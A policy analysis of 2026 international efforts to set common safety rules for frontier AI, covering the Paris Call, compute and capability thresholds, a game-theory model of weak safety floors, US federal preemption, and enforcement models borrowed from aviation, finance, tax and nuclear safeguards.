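On 21 September the Call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government published it a day later with 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Campaigners soon counted more than 27 heads of state and government. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Among the signatories, the Commission has the most direct power over American developers because it enforces the AI Act.

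Three non-profit groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, welcomed the Call but wanted a firmer commitment. They responded on 24 September with AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. The groups object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on it. They want governments to turn those limits into one threshold that outsiders verify, and to start negotiating it now.

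### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, some in Paris and some by video, including heads of government, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the French presidency's claim that companies had never before made such commitments to a coordinated international response. The claim is doubtful, since sixteen companies had made commitments in Seoul and the Paris text cites those commitments. It is new, however, for governments and companies to sign the same text.

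The text's commitments vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which the AI Act mostly leaves out. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives outsiders little access could continue to do so. AI Safety Connect's much stricter statement would let auditors, not companies, decide what to test and publish the results on their own authority.

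All signatories commit to "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", so the duty depends on each country's rules. A developer whose home government recognises no binding standard has little to comply with, and the common declaration reproduces the differences between national laws.

The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Outsiders could easily check whether the repository exists. The text is weaker on incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about serious ones, including between governments, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

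Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. They also commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee of a signatory company in Paris could benefit from this, but her colleague in San Francisco could do so only if the company chose to extend the protection to her or state law already provided it.

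The published lists of signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The latest official list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dates from 10 November. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, making nine governments and nine companies.

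Japan says it did not sign. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color. The Dutch officials may therefore have listed participants as signatories, in which case the British and Sierra Leonean signatures are uncertain too.

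The wording differs slightly between versions. The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add verification to that list.

The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent attended. Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither list of companies, though all three had signed in Seoul. Germany, Australia and Singapore had backed the Call for Control but are missing from the Paris lists. The Paris Call remains open for signature, so others may still join.

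*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The criticism is accurate, because a company that broke every promise in the Paris Call would face no penalty under it. For most of the promises, nobody could even prove the breach, because the text sets no level or date. CeSIA had already argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that companies eventually abandon or get around voluntary principles, and that an international body should verify red lines instead.

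The Seoul commitments are a partial answer to CeSIA's objection. They had no penalties either, but most of the companies published frameworks, and California later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. A voluntary promise can prepare the way for a law if it is concrete enough to copy. The repository and the shutdown mechanism might be concrete enough, but a promise to support evaluation "where appropriate" would not be.

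### Weights, bans and pace

Only the Seoul commitments cover the security of model weights. Their omission from the later texts is serious because theft defeats most of the other duties. A developer can shut down the copies on its own servers, which is all the Paris Call asks, but it cannot shut down a stolen copy, and the thief has no duty to test the model or report incidents. The Paris signatories acknowledge a related danger, *abliteration*, in which someone edits a model's published weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers promise no particular measure against it, and the text also asks them to preserve the benefits of publishing weights.

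Bans can apply to uses or to capabilities. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would restrict users and add little to existing law. A ban on capabilities would restrict developers, for example by forbidding them to build a system that can copy itself to other computers without permission. This would prevent more harm, but governments would have to agree on a test for the forbidden ability before they could enforce it. The red-lines appeal left negotiators to choose between the two kinds of ban, which helped it attract supporters but postponed disagreement over the choice.

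A limit on pace is harder still, because rivals have to slow down together. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to restrict output, so the coordination in Amodei's second step might need government permission. The Seoul commitments include a stopping rule, but it depends on limits that each company sets. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company's duty to delay a highly capable model depends partly on its rivals, which is difficult to reconcile with an unconditional promise to stop.

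### What should trigger the duties

None of these duties can become law until legislators say which models they cover. Training compute is the easiest criterion to measure. A developer calculates the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. For example, 25,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, perform 10^26 operations in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The developer knows this total before training starts, and chip purchases and electricity bills leave a record of the computing used.

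But a fixed compute threshold is a weak stand-in for risk. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, a dangerous ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and a company could build a model that has it while staying far below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more developers will also cross the threshold with models that are no longer among the most capable.

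Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A model trained only on genetic sequences may need little compute and still help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, therefore set its reporting threshold for such models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Developers can also use distillation to transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one with comparatively little training.

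The Strategic Foresight Group's figure is too imprecise to apply as it stands. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be covered at the lower end of the figure's range but not at the upper end. The think tank would also have to decide which operations count. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and including them matters more as developers use more of their compute on those stages.

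Capability tests come closer to measuring the risks that governments fear. To find out whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, testers can give beginners a harmless laboratory task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. But the results are hard to interpret. If 10 percent of beginners would succeed without the model and 25 percent with it, a trial with 40 people in each group would miss the difference more than half the time by the usual statistical standard. The developer could then accurately report a negative result, even though critics could rightly object that the sample was too small.

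Governments could also disagree about the threshold itself. Neither science nor any of the six proposals settles whether a rise from 10 to 25 percent is too much, and those with different attitudes to risk will answer differently. Self-improvement is even harder to measure, because a company whose threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress has to estimate how fast it would have advanced without the model.

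Another weakness is that testers can't measure an ability until the model has it, and by then the developer may have used the model internally for weeks, or thieves may have stolen it. A limit on training would therefore need a trigger that developers can calculate in advance, such as the amount of compute.

A sensible baseline would use both compute and capability. Developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold would have to notify a government before training and test their models, and the safeguards required would depend on the models' capabilities. The EU already works roughly this way, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it falls below the compute threshold. If the common threshold were 10^26 operations and countries were free to set stricter ones, the EU could keep its lower threshold.

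### Whether any of them covers labour or data

None of the six proposals sets rules on the pay, hours or health of data workers, or on the use of copyrighted works or personal data in training. The disclosure duty in the Paris Call covers what a model can do and how it might fail, but not its training data. The red-lines appeal lists mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights among its dangers, but unemployment concerns people whom AI replaces, and the appeal proposes no labour standard.

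The whistleblower clause of the Paris Call comes closest to protecting data labellers. It covers "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which could include a labeller at an outsourcing firm who sees a model explain how to make a toxin. She could report the model's answer under the clause, but not her wages or how reading violent text all day affects her, unless a government counted these as systemic risks.

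Broader texts exist, but they require less. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments adopted the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covered subjects from jobs to the environment. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that China was among the signatories. At most nine governments have signed the Paris Call of 2026. The difference suggests that governments sign more readily when a text requires nothing specific of them, though it may also reflect the 2025 summit's much longer guest list.

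### A narrow baseline or a broad one

Supporters of a narrow baseline want common rules only for catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted pandemics and loss of control. The two-country game supports this position, since competition weakens rules most easily where the harm falls mainly abroad. A narrow baseline would also place duties on far fewer companies, and monitoring a handful of developers is cheaper than monitoring every employer that uses AI.

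A narrow text should also be easier to negotiate. The Strategic Foresight Group argues that governments compete over chips and leadership but increasingly agree on preventing the worst threats. However, the group's own plan shows how difficult it is to stay narrow. It covers four risks: attacks on critical infrastructure, biological or chemical weapons, autonomous systems that humans cannot control, and large-scale misinformation and manipulation. China and the United States could not easily agree on what counts as misinformation, because China restricts political content that American law protects.

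The case against a narrow baseline follows Revesz's warning that minimum rules shift competition to areas they don't cover, in this case labour protection and data rules. The people harmed would have less influence than a frontier laboratory. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing data rules while leaving the duties on general-purpose models in place. This fits that prediction, though the EU's lack of frontier developers could explain it just as well.

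A narrow safety baseline would not stop clients moving labelling work between countries, but it probably would not speed this up much either, because they were doing it long before anyone proposed a common safety rule. The greater danger is that governments, which have limited time for AI diplomacy, would announce that they had agreed on "minimum rules for AI", and pressure for rules on labour and data could then fade.

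A narrow baseline also gives countries without frontier developers less reason to join, since they would gain some protection but no say over data or jobs and no access to the technology. The Call for Control seems to recognise this, as it insists on strengthening oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Some campaigners already cooperate across these subjects. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as groups such as ControlAI that campaign on catastrophic risk.

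Negotiators could keep the frontier text short by leaving pay to the ILO convention and privacy to the data treaties, despite the gaps in both. One labour clause would still belong in it, because labellers' judgements help train the filters that block dangerous answers. If a quota gives a labeller twenty seconds to decide whether a chemistry answer is harmful, she will make more mistakes, and the filter will learn from those mistakes.

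## How strict a common minimum should be, and the case against one

Governments that agree on which duties to include still have to decide how strict to make them. A weak minimum leaves every country free to do more, but it may also lead countries to do less than they otherwise would, because each knows how much the others have to do.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how weak safety rules could backfire when two companies build one product in turn. A general developer makes a base model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each decides how much to invest in the product's performance and in its safety. Costs are quadratic, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. The companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. A regulator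 can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

### What a weak floor does to the two developers

The effect appears even in a simpler version in which the companies choose only safety. Let x be the safety that the general developer builds in and y the safety of the finished product. In the paper's numerical example, revenue equals y, the general developer's cost is x², and the specialist's cost is (y − x)². If the companies split the revenue evenly, the general developer earns y/2 − x² and the specialist earns y/2 − (y − x)².

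Without regulation, each company adds safety up to 0.25, the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 3/16, or about 0.188.

Now a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 the two developers would have reached without a rule. The general developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 regardless, so it does no safety work and earns 0.245. The specialist pays for all the safety work and keeps 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the general developer earns more by continuing its safety work as before.

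Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the revenue split once they know the rule. With the floor at 0.49, the split that maximizes their joint profit gives the general developer about 88 percent of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit, and safety is again 0.49. They prove that, with quadratic costs, some weak floor on the specialist backfires for every split that gives both companies a share.

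The table keeps the even split and varies the floors.

| Floor for the general developer | Floor for the specialist | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Regulating both companies doubles safety and leaves each better off than without any rule. They couldn't achieve this by promising each other to do more. Once the general developer has built in safety of 0.5, the specialist earns most by adding only 0.25, so the general developer has no reason to trust the specialist's promise. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies ask for regulation.

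A floor on just one company falls short, whichever company it covers. If it applies only to the general developer, safety stops at 0.75 and that company earns less than it would without regulation, so it has reason to oppose the rule. A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety to 1, but the general developer takes all the profit.

Weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist still backfired when Laufer and colleagues added performance to the game and solved 49,686 versions of it by computer. In their examples with a floor on the specialist alone, the general developer invested only in performance and left safety to the specialist. The researchers did not test the theory against a real regulation. The theory also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, and it leaves out rival developers and harm to third parties, two of the main reasons for regulating frontier models.

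### From companies to countries

The general developer can cut its safety work because somebody else has to do the rest. Two countries competing for laboratories can't rely on each other this way, because a minimum in China would not make American models safer if the United States relaxed its rules. In the two-country game, a minimum below what both countries already require would change nothing, so the finding that a minimum can backfire doesn't prove that a weak treaty lowers standards.

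The result applies better when countries regulate different stages of the same product. Suppose an American company develops a base model and a Brazilian company adapts it for hospitals. If a treaty set minimum rules only for the uses of AI, Brazil would have to enforce them against the Brazilian company, and the American developer could leave more of the safety work to that company. Mutual recognition creates a similar dependence. If Japan accepts British tests and knows Britain must keep testing, it may cut its own testing staff.

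The finding about commitment carries over more easily, because countries in the two-country game also gain from strict rules that neither can trust the other to keep. It suggests setting the minimum above what participants would do anyway. A minimum at the level of current practice would still stop backsliding, a benefit the model does not include. Anthropic could not have dropped its pledge to pause so easily if a law had required it.

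### One American bill as a ceiling and as a floor

Section 9(b) of the *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would set a ceiling on state rules by barring states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases.

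The ban has no end date. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have limited it to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Utah's Doug Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports his remark as a criticism of the frontier bill, but the July text would block the states for longer than three years.

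Illinois has the strictest of the three existing state frontier laws. The July clause would end its requirements for published safety frameworks, yearly outside audits and 72-hour incident reports to state agencies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois, New York and California laws as targets, even though the clause uses the word "new". Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas. Its attorney general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and help enforce the federal duties.

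The federal bill would also require audits, but of a different set of companies. Suppose two developers both have models that exceed 10^26 operations. The first earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require it to have a yearly audit from 2028, but the federal bill would not, because it requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. The second earns $200 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over the same period. It would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

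Under the July clause, nobody would have to audit the first company. Under the floor Trahan outlined in November, both companies would face an audit if courts compared the two laws duty by duty. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find the federal one more protective and strike down the Illinois audit requirement. The full text of the rewrite could settle this by stating which comparison to use.

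The July ceiling is fairly high. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. This goes beyond the compliance audit in Illinois. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill's weakness would show later, because federal officials could raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. Its ban on state rules, however, covers developers of any size. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, neither the states nor federal officials could apply the disclosure, audit and reporting duties to it until Congress changed the law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal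 framework for frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

Industry wants a single set of AI rules because having many is expensive. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center instead wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard, which would give states less reason to add their own. Any version would have to be reintroduced in the Congress that begins in January.

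### The case against common rules

Nobody yet knows which safety rules work best, and governments learn partly by trying different ones. Fiefia calls the US states "laboratories of democracy". Illinois added audits less than a year after California chose disclosure without them, and regulators may later be able to compare the results. A common minimum that lets countries go further allows experiments only with stricter rules. If it required audits, a country could not replace them with heavy liability for damage. The agreement could accept equivalent measures, but audits and liability are hard to compare.

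Common rules can also make an early mistake hard to correct. A compute threshold loses its value as algorithms improve, and states can take years to amend a treaty. Review dates help if the agreement also settles what happens when the review ends in deadlock. The mistake remains if the old rule stays in force, but if the rule expires, any country that dislikes it can block agreement until it lapses. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer solves part of this problem by letting a two-thirds majority tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list and bind every party. Negotiators could put AI thresholds and test methods in an annex that can be changed the same way, but the United States and China would both have to accept that they could be outvoted.

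Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. They can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up can, and it is cheaper to lobby one negotiation than dozens of legislatures. Limiting the duties to the largest developers removes most of the burden on small competitors but doesn't reduce the large companies' influence over the rules, since they employ many of the people who understand the technology. The FRONTIER Act forbids financial ties between a developer and its auditor but still lets the developer choose the auditor. A size limit also leaves out a small company with a dangerous model, so it gives some protection against regulatory capture but makes the rules somewhat less safe.

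For poorer countries, the objection is partly about priorities. A government with a handful of technical staff may do more good by pursuing online fraud than by setting up an office to test frontier models that nobody builds there. An agreement can reduce this burden by applying only to the largest developers, which leaves such a government almost nothing to inspect. It can also allow more time, as the WTO did when it gave the least-developed countries until 2034 to apply most of its intellectual property rules. Neither provision helps if strict rules lead developers to stop publishing model weights, which local companies can adapt without paying for access. Negotiators would have to make a separate bargain that offers access to models or computing power in return.

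None of these designs solves the problem of bargaining down to the least willing country. A minimum that lets countries set stricter rules limits the legal damage, but governments may come to treat it as enough. New York, for example, weakened its frontier AI law when aligning it with California's, although nothing obliged it to. A smaller group of willing countries could agree on a stricter minimum, but without the United States the group would have direct authority over few frontier developers.

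### Living with fragmentation

Some people think governments should stop trying to write common rules. Lancieri and colleagues see no harm in differences that cost companies little and reflect what each country wants. Another argument is that separate rules are more resilient. If every country relies on the same flawed test, they all miss the same danger. With separate regulators, one of them may catch it, and a fix made to the model for European regulators often protects users in Kenya too.

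This is a good argument for varied rules on everyday uses of AI, but a weaker one for dangers that a single careless country could cause. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 2 percent chance over a decade of allowing a model to help cause a pandemic. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. If a single country eliminates its risk, the total falls only to about 17 percent, but if all ten halve theirs, it falls below 10 percent.

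Supporters of fragmentation can reply that a common rule makes the ten chances less independent, because one blind spot in the shared test would affect all of them. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing on what developers must test for and how strong the evidence must be, while letting each testing institute keep some of its own methods and questions. The institutes' results would then be harder to compare, and countries would find it harder to accept one another's tests.

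## How a common minimum could be checked and enforced

A country that agrees to common rules can still gain by ignoring them. In the two-country game, with k = 1, m = 3, h = 6 and s = 0.5, a country that relaxes its rules alone ends with a payoff of +1 and leaves its strict rival with −6. An agreement holds only if a country loses more than it gains by relaxing its rules. Strict countries can impose such a loss by restricting access to their markets.

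### The game with a penalty

Let p be what a lax country loses when a strict one shuts out its AI products. A country that goes lax alone now gets 1 − p, compared with 0 if it stays strict, so going lax alone leaves it worse off when p is above 1. If both countries are lax, neither imposes the penalty and each still gets −5. The results for p = 2 are below, with A's result first.

| | B strict | B lax |
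|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| **A lax** | −1, −6 | −5, −5 |

When both countries are strict, neither wants to change, because going lax alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −1. When both are lax, neither wants to change either, because going strict alone would lower its payoff from −5 to −6. So the penalty can protect an existing agreement, but it doesn't start one. If A goes strict anyway and B believes that A will stick to it, B will follow, because it gets 0 by going strict and −1 by staying lax. The risk for A is that B doesn't believe it and stays lax, which leaves A with −6.

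With more countries, a group has to start together. In the ten-country version, a country gains 0.4 by going lax even though no companies move. Suppose that access to each strict country's market is worth 0.1 to every other country. A group of four would not last, because a member that left would lose only 0.3. A group of six would last, because a member that left would lose 0.5, and outsiders would join because they would lose 0.6 by staying out. Real markets differ in size, so a group that included the EU would need fewer members.

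### Five systems already in use

Governments have built penalties of this kind, or tried to, in several other fields.

| System | Trigger | Who inspects | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | A government supervises its airlines badly | A UN agency, the EU and the United States | Large markets ban or restrict that country's airlines |
| Money-laundering controls | A country does badly in a review | Experts from other countries | Public listing, after which banks add checks |
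| Bank capital | A bank has too little shareholders' money | National supervisors | Limits on dividends and bonuses |
| Minimum company tax | A large group pays less than 15 percent in a country | Tax authorities | Another country collects the difference |
| Nuclear safeguards | Material is missing or a state refuses access | A UN-linked agency | Report to the Security Council |

**Aviation.** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety standards and audits how well governments apply them. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, from a UN Foundation newsletter, traces this division of work to a 1944 conference in Chicago. The conference agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, but the American and British delegates couldn't agree on routes and fares, so countries later settled those in pairs.

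The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had carried out audit activities in 187 member states, or 97 percent, by January 2025. In its 2022 to 2024 cycle, it found that states had implemented about 69 percent of the required oversight on average, and only 56 percent for accident investigation. Large markets can penalise inadequate oversight by banning airlines. The EU had 154 airlines under a ban in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Of these, 126 were banned because the authorities in 16 countries supervised them inadequately, according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*.

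The EU banned every Kyrgyz airline when it first published its air safety list in 2006, and lifted the ban only in June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026)). ch-aviation reports that the Kyrgyz regulator had suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to get off the list. The ban did change how the government behaved, but it took two decades. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* cites an ICAO report, with data to 2010, in which countries with better audit results had fewer accidents. Richer countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft, so the audits may be only part of the reason.

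The system's worst failure came after the United States, its strongest regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX and other countries largely relied on that approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, sends experts from other countries to review a government's laws and how well it enforces them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list". FATF doesn't ask anyone to punish them, but banks and investors become more careful about dealing with them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimates that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average. Some of that drop could come from the problems that put the country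 on the list.

FATF's pressure works best on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF never put the country on its grey list.

**Bank capital.** The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards that national authorities apply without a global bank regulator (Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). Its current rules require banks to fund at least 7 percent of risk-weighted assets with common shareholders' money, or limit dividends and bonuses. At large international banks, that ratio rose from about 7 percent in 2011 to about 13 percent a decade later, though investors also demanded safer banks after the 2008 crisis.

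The first Basel accord shows how a small group of countries can get others to adopt a common standard. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint capital standard, which threatened to put foreign banks at a disadvantage in New York and London. Japan reached an agreement with them, and the wider Basel Committee adopted an accord in 1988. The Basel system is weaker at making its members comply. In 2014 the Committee graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant" but could not impose a penalty.

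**Minimum tax.** Since 2024 dozens of governments have applied a minimum rate of 15 percent to multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million. If a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, its home country can collect the missing €10 million (ignoring a deduction for staff and buildings). If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country then gains little from its low rate and might as well collect the money itself. Bermuda, long a tax haven, introduced a 15 percent tax in 2025.

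This penalty is unusually credible because it raises money for the country that imposes it, but it still failed against the largest economy. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the global minimum tax deal had no force in the United States, and Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the penalty to American companies. The G7 agreed that June to exempt American groups if Congress dropped the extra tax, and the wider group of more than 140 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. A low-tax country can still tax an American subsidiary in its territory, but other governments can no longer collect the missing tax.

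The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a standard safeguards agreement, its inspectors visit sites that the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. This led to the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors inspect undeclared sites at short notice.

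Saudi Arabia hasn't signed the protocol. A text it negotiated with the United States lets inspectors into declared sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there (The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*). Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. If a state refuses inspections, the agency can only report it to the Security Council, whose five veto-holders don't have to accept inspections of their own weapons programmes. Nobody can measure how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the agency.

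### Four designs for AI

In all five systems, the most powerful members felt the least pressure. That matters more for AI than for aviation or banking, since the United States and China host most of the developers that common rules are meant to restrain.

| Design | Who inspects whom | What happens to a country that refuses | Without the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | An international body audits national regulators | Members block its AI products and may withhold chips | Possible, but members would have to bar leading models |
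| International AI agency | The agency audits national regimes and data centres | It can't import advanced chips | Fails without the United States, weakens without China |
| UN framework convention | Undecided | Nothing, unless a later protocol provides for it | Possible, but would bind few frontier developers directly |
| Market-access club | Members' regulators and chosen auditors test companies | Its developers must still comply to sell to members | Partly works |

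Under *jurisdictional certification*, an international body would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, drawing on international oversight of aviation and of money laundering (through the Financial Action Task Force). Certified countries would refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could also stop selling those countries specialised hardware. Auditors would mainly check whether the national regulator does its job, so they might not need access to model weights. According to Chatham House, China can't accept such access.

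The ban on imports made with uncertified AI is too broad to enforce as written. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and soon most goods will have some AI in their supply chain. A ban on selling uncertified models would be easier to enforce. The United States would probably fail an honest first audit, because its federal safety rules for frontier developers are still voluntary. Members would then have to bar the leading American models or certify a country that didn't qualify.

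*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency that would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes. The agency would then monitor national rules and later try out data-centre inspections. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A second agreement would allow advanced chips only into countries whose rules the agency had certified.

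That gives governments a strong reason to join, and it suits an industry with few suppliers. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 makers of each item on the main nuclear export-control list. But the plan needs the US government's support, because American companies design most of the chips. China is already building its own chips, so the threat would weaken there over time. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades.

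Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards on 26 September 2026. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he presented it as one option to explore and pointed to the UN's telecommunications agency and the IAEA as models. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. Biometric Update notes that it is still unclear whether one country would recognise another's evaluation and whether the new body would have its own enforcement powers.

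Earlier framework conventions have had very different results. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer led within two years to the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it. Every UN member eventually joined. The 1992 climate convention led to binding targets in 1997 that the United States never ratified. UN talks on autonomous weapons go back to 2013, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered a setback. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses that setback in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* (Goldberg).

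Singapore seems to want a modest start. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small pilot on incident reporting instead of an "elaborate new international architecture" (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). Participation could stay voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, wants to move faster. In Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

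A *market-access club* needs the fewest signatures. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members require testing before release and independent audits for entry to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Those economies together produce about as much as the United States. President Macron told the Barbados summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed it by then, twice the number on the official list two weeks earlier. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted AI to be sold only if governments had a "kill switch" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

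A club could enforce its rules on American companies through their sales in member countries, without the US government's consent. But India didn't sign the Call for Control in September, and Japan says it didn't sign the Paris Call, so two of the largest proposed members have yet to show that they want such a club. A Chinese developer that publishes its model weights for free would also be hard to penalise, since it has few sales to lose.

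Experts disagree about how much leverage the club would have. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls pursuing it unrealistic and urges campaigners in these countries to work on safe use instead. He accepts, however, that conditions on selling a model affect how companies develop it in practice, because building separate products is infeasible. Brookings considers collective effort by middle powers crucial but thinks it should stay modest and protect their choice of suppliers. The game suggests that both sides could be right, because a threat from three or four countries may achieve nothing, while the same threat from ten could change what developers do everywhere.

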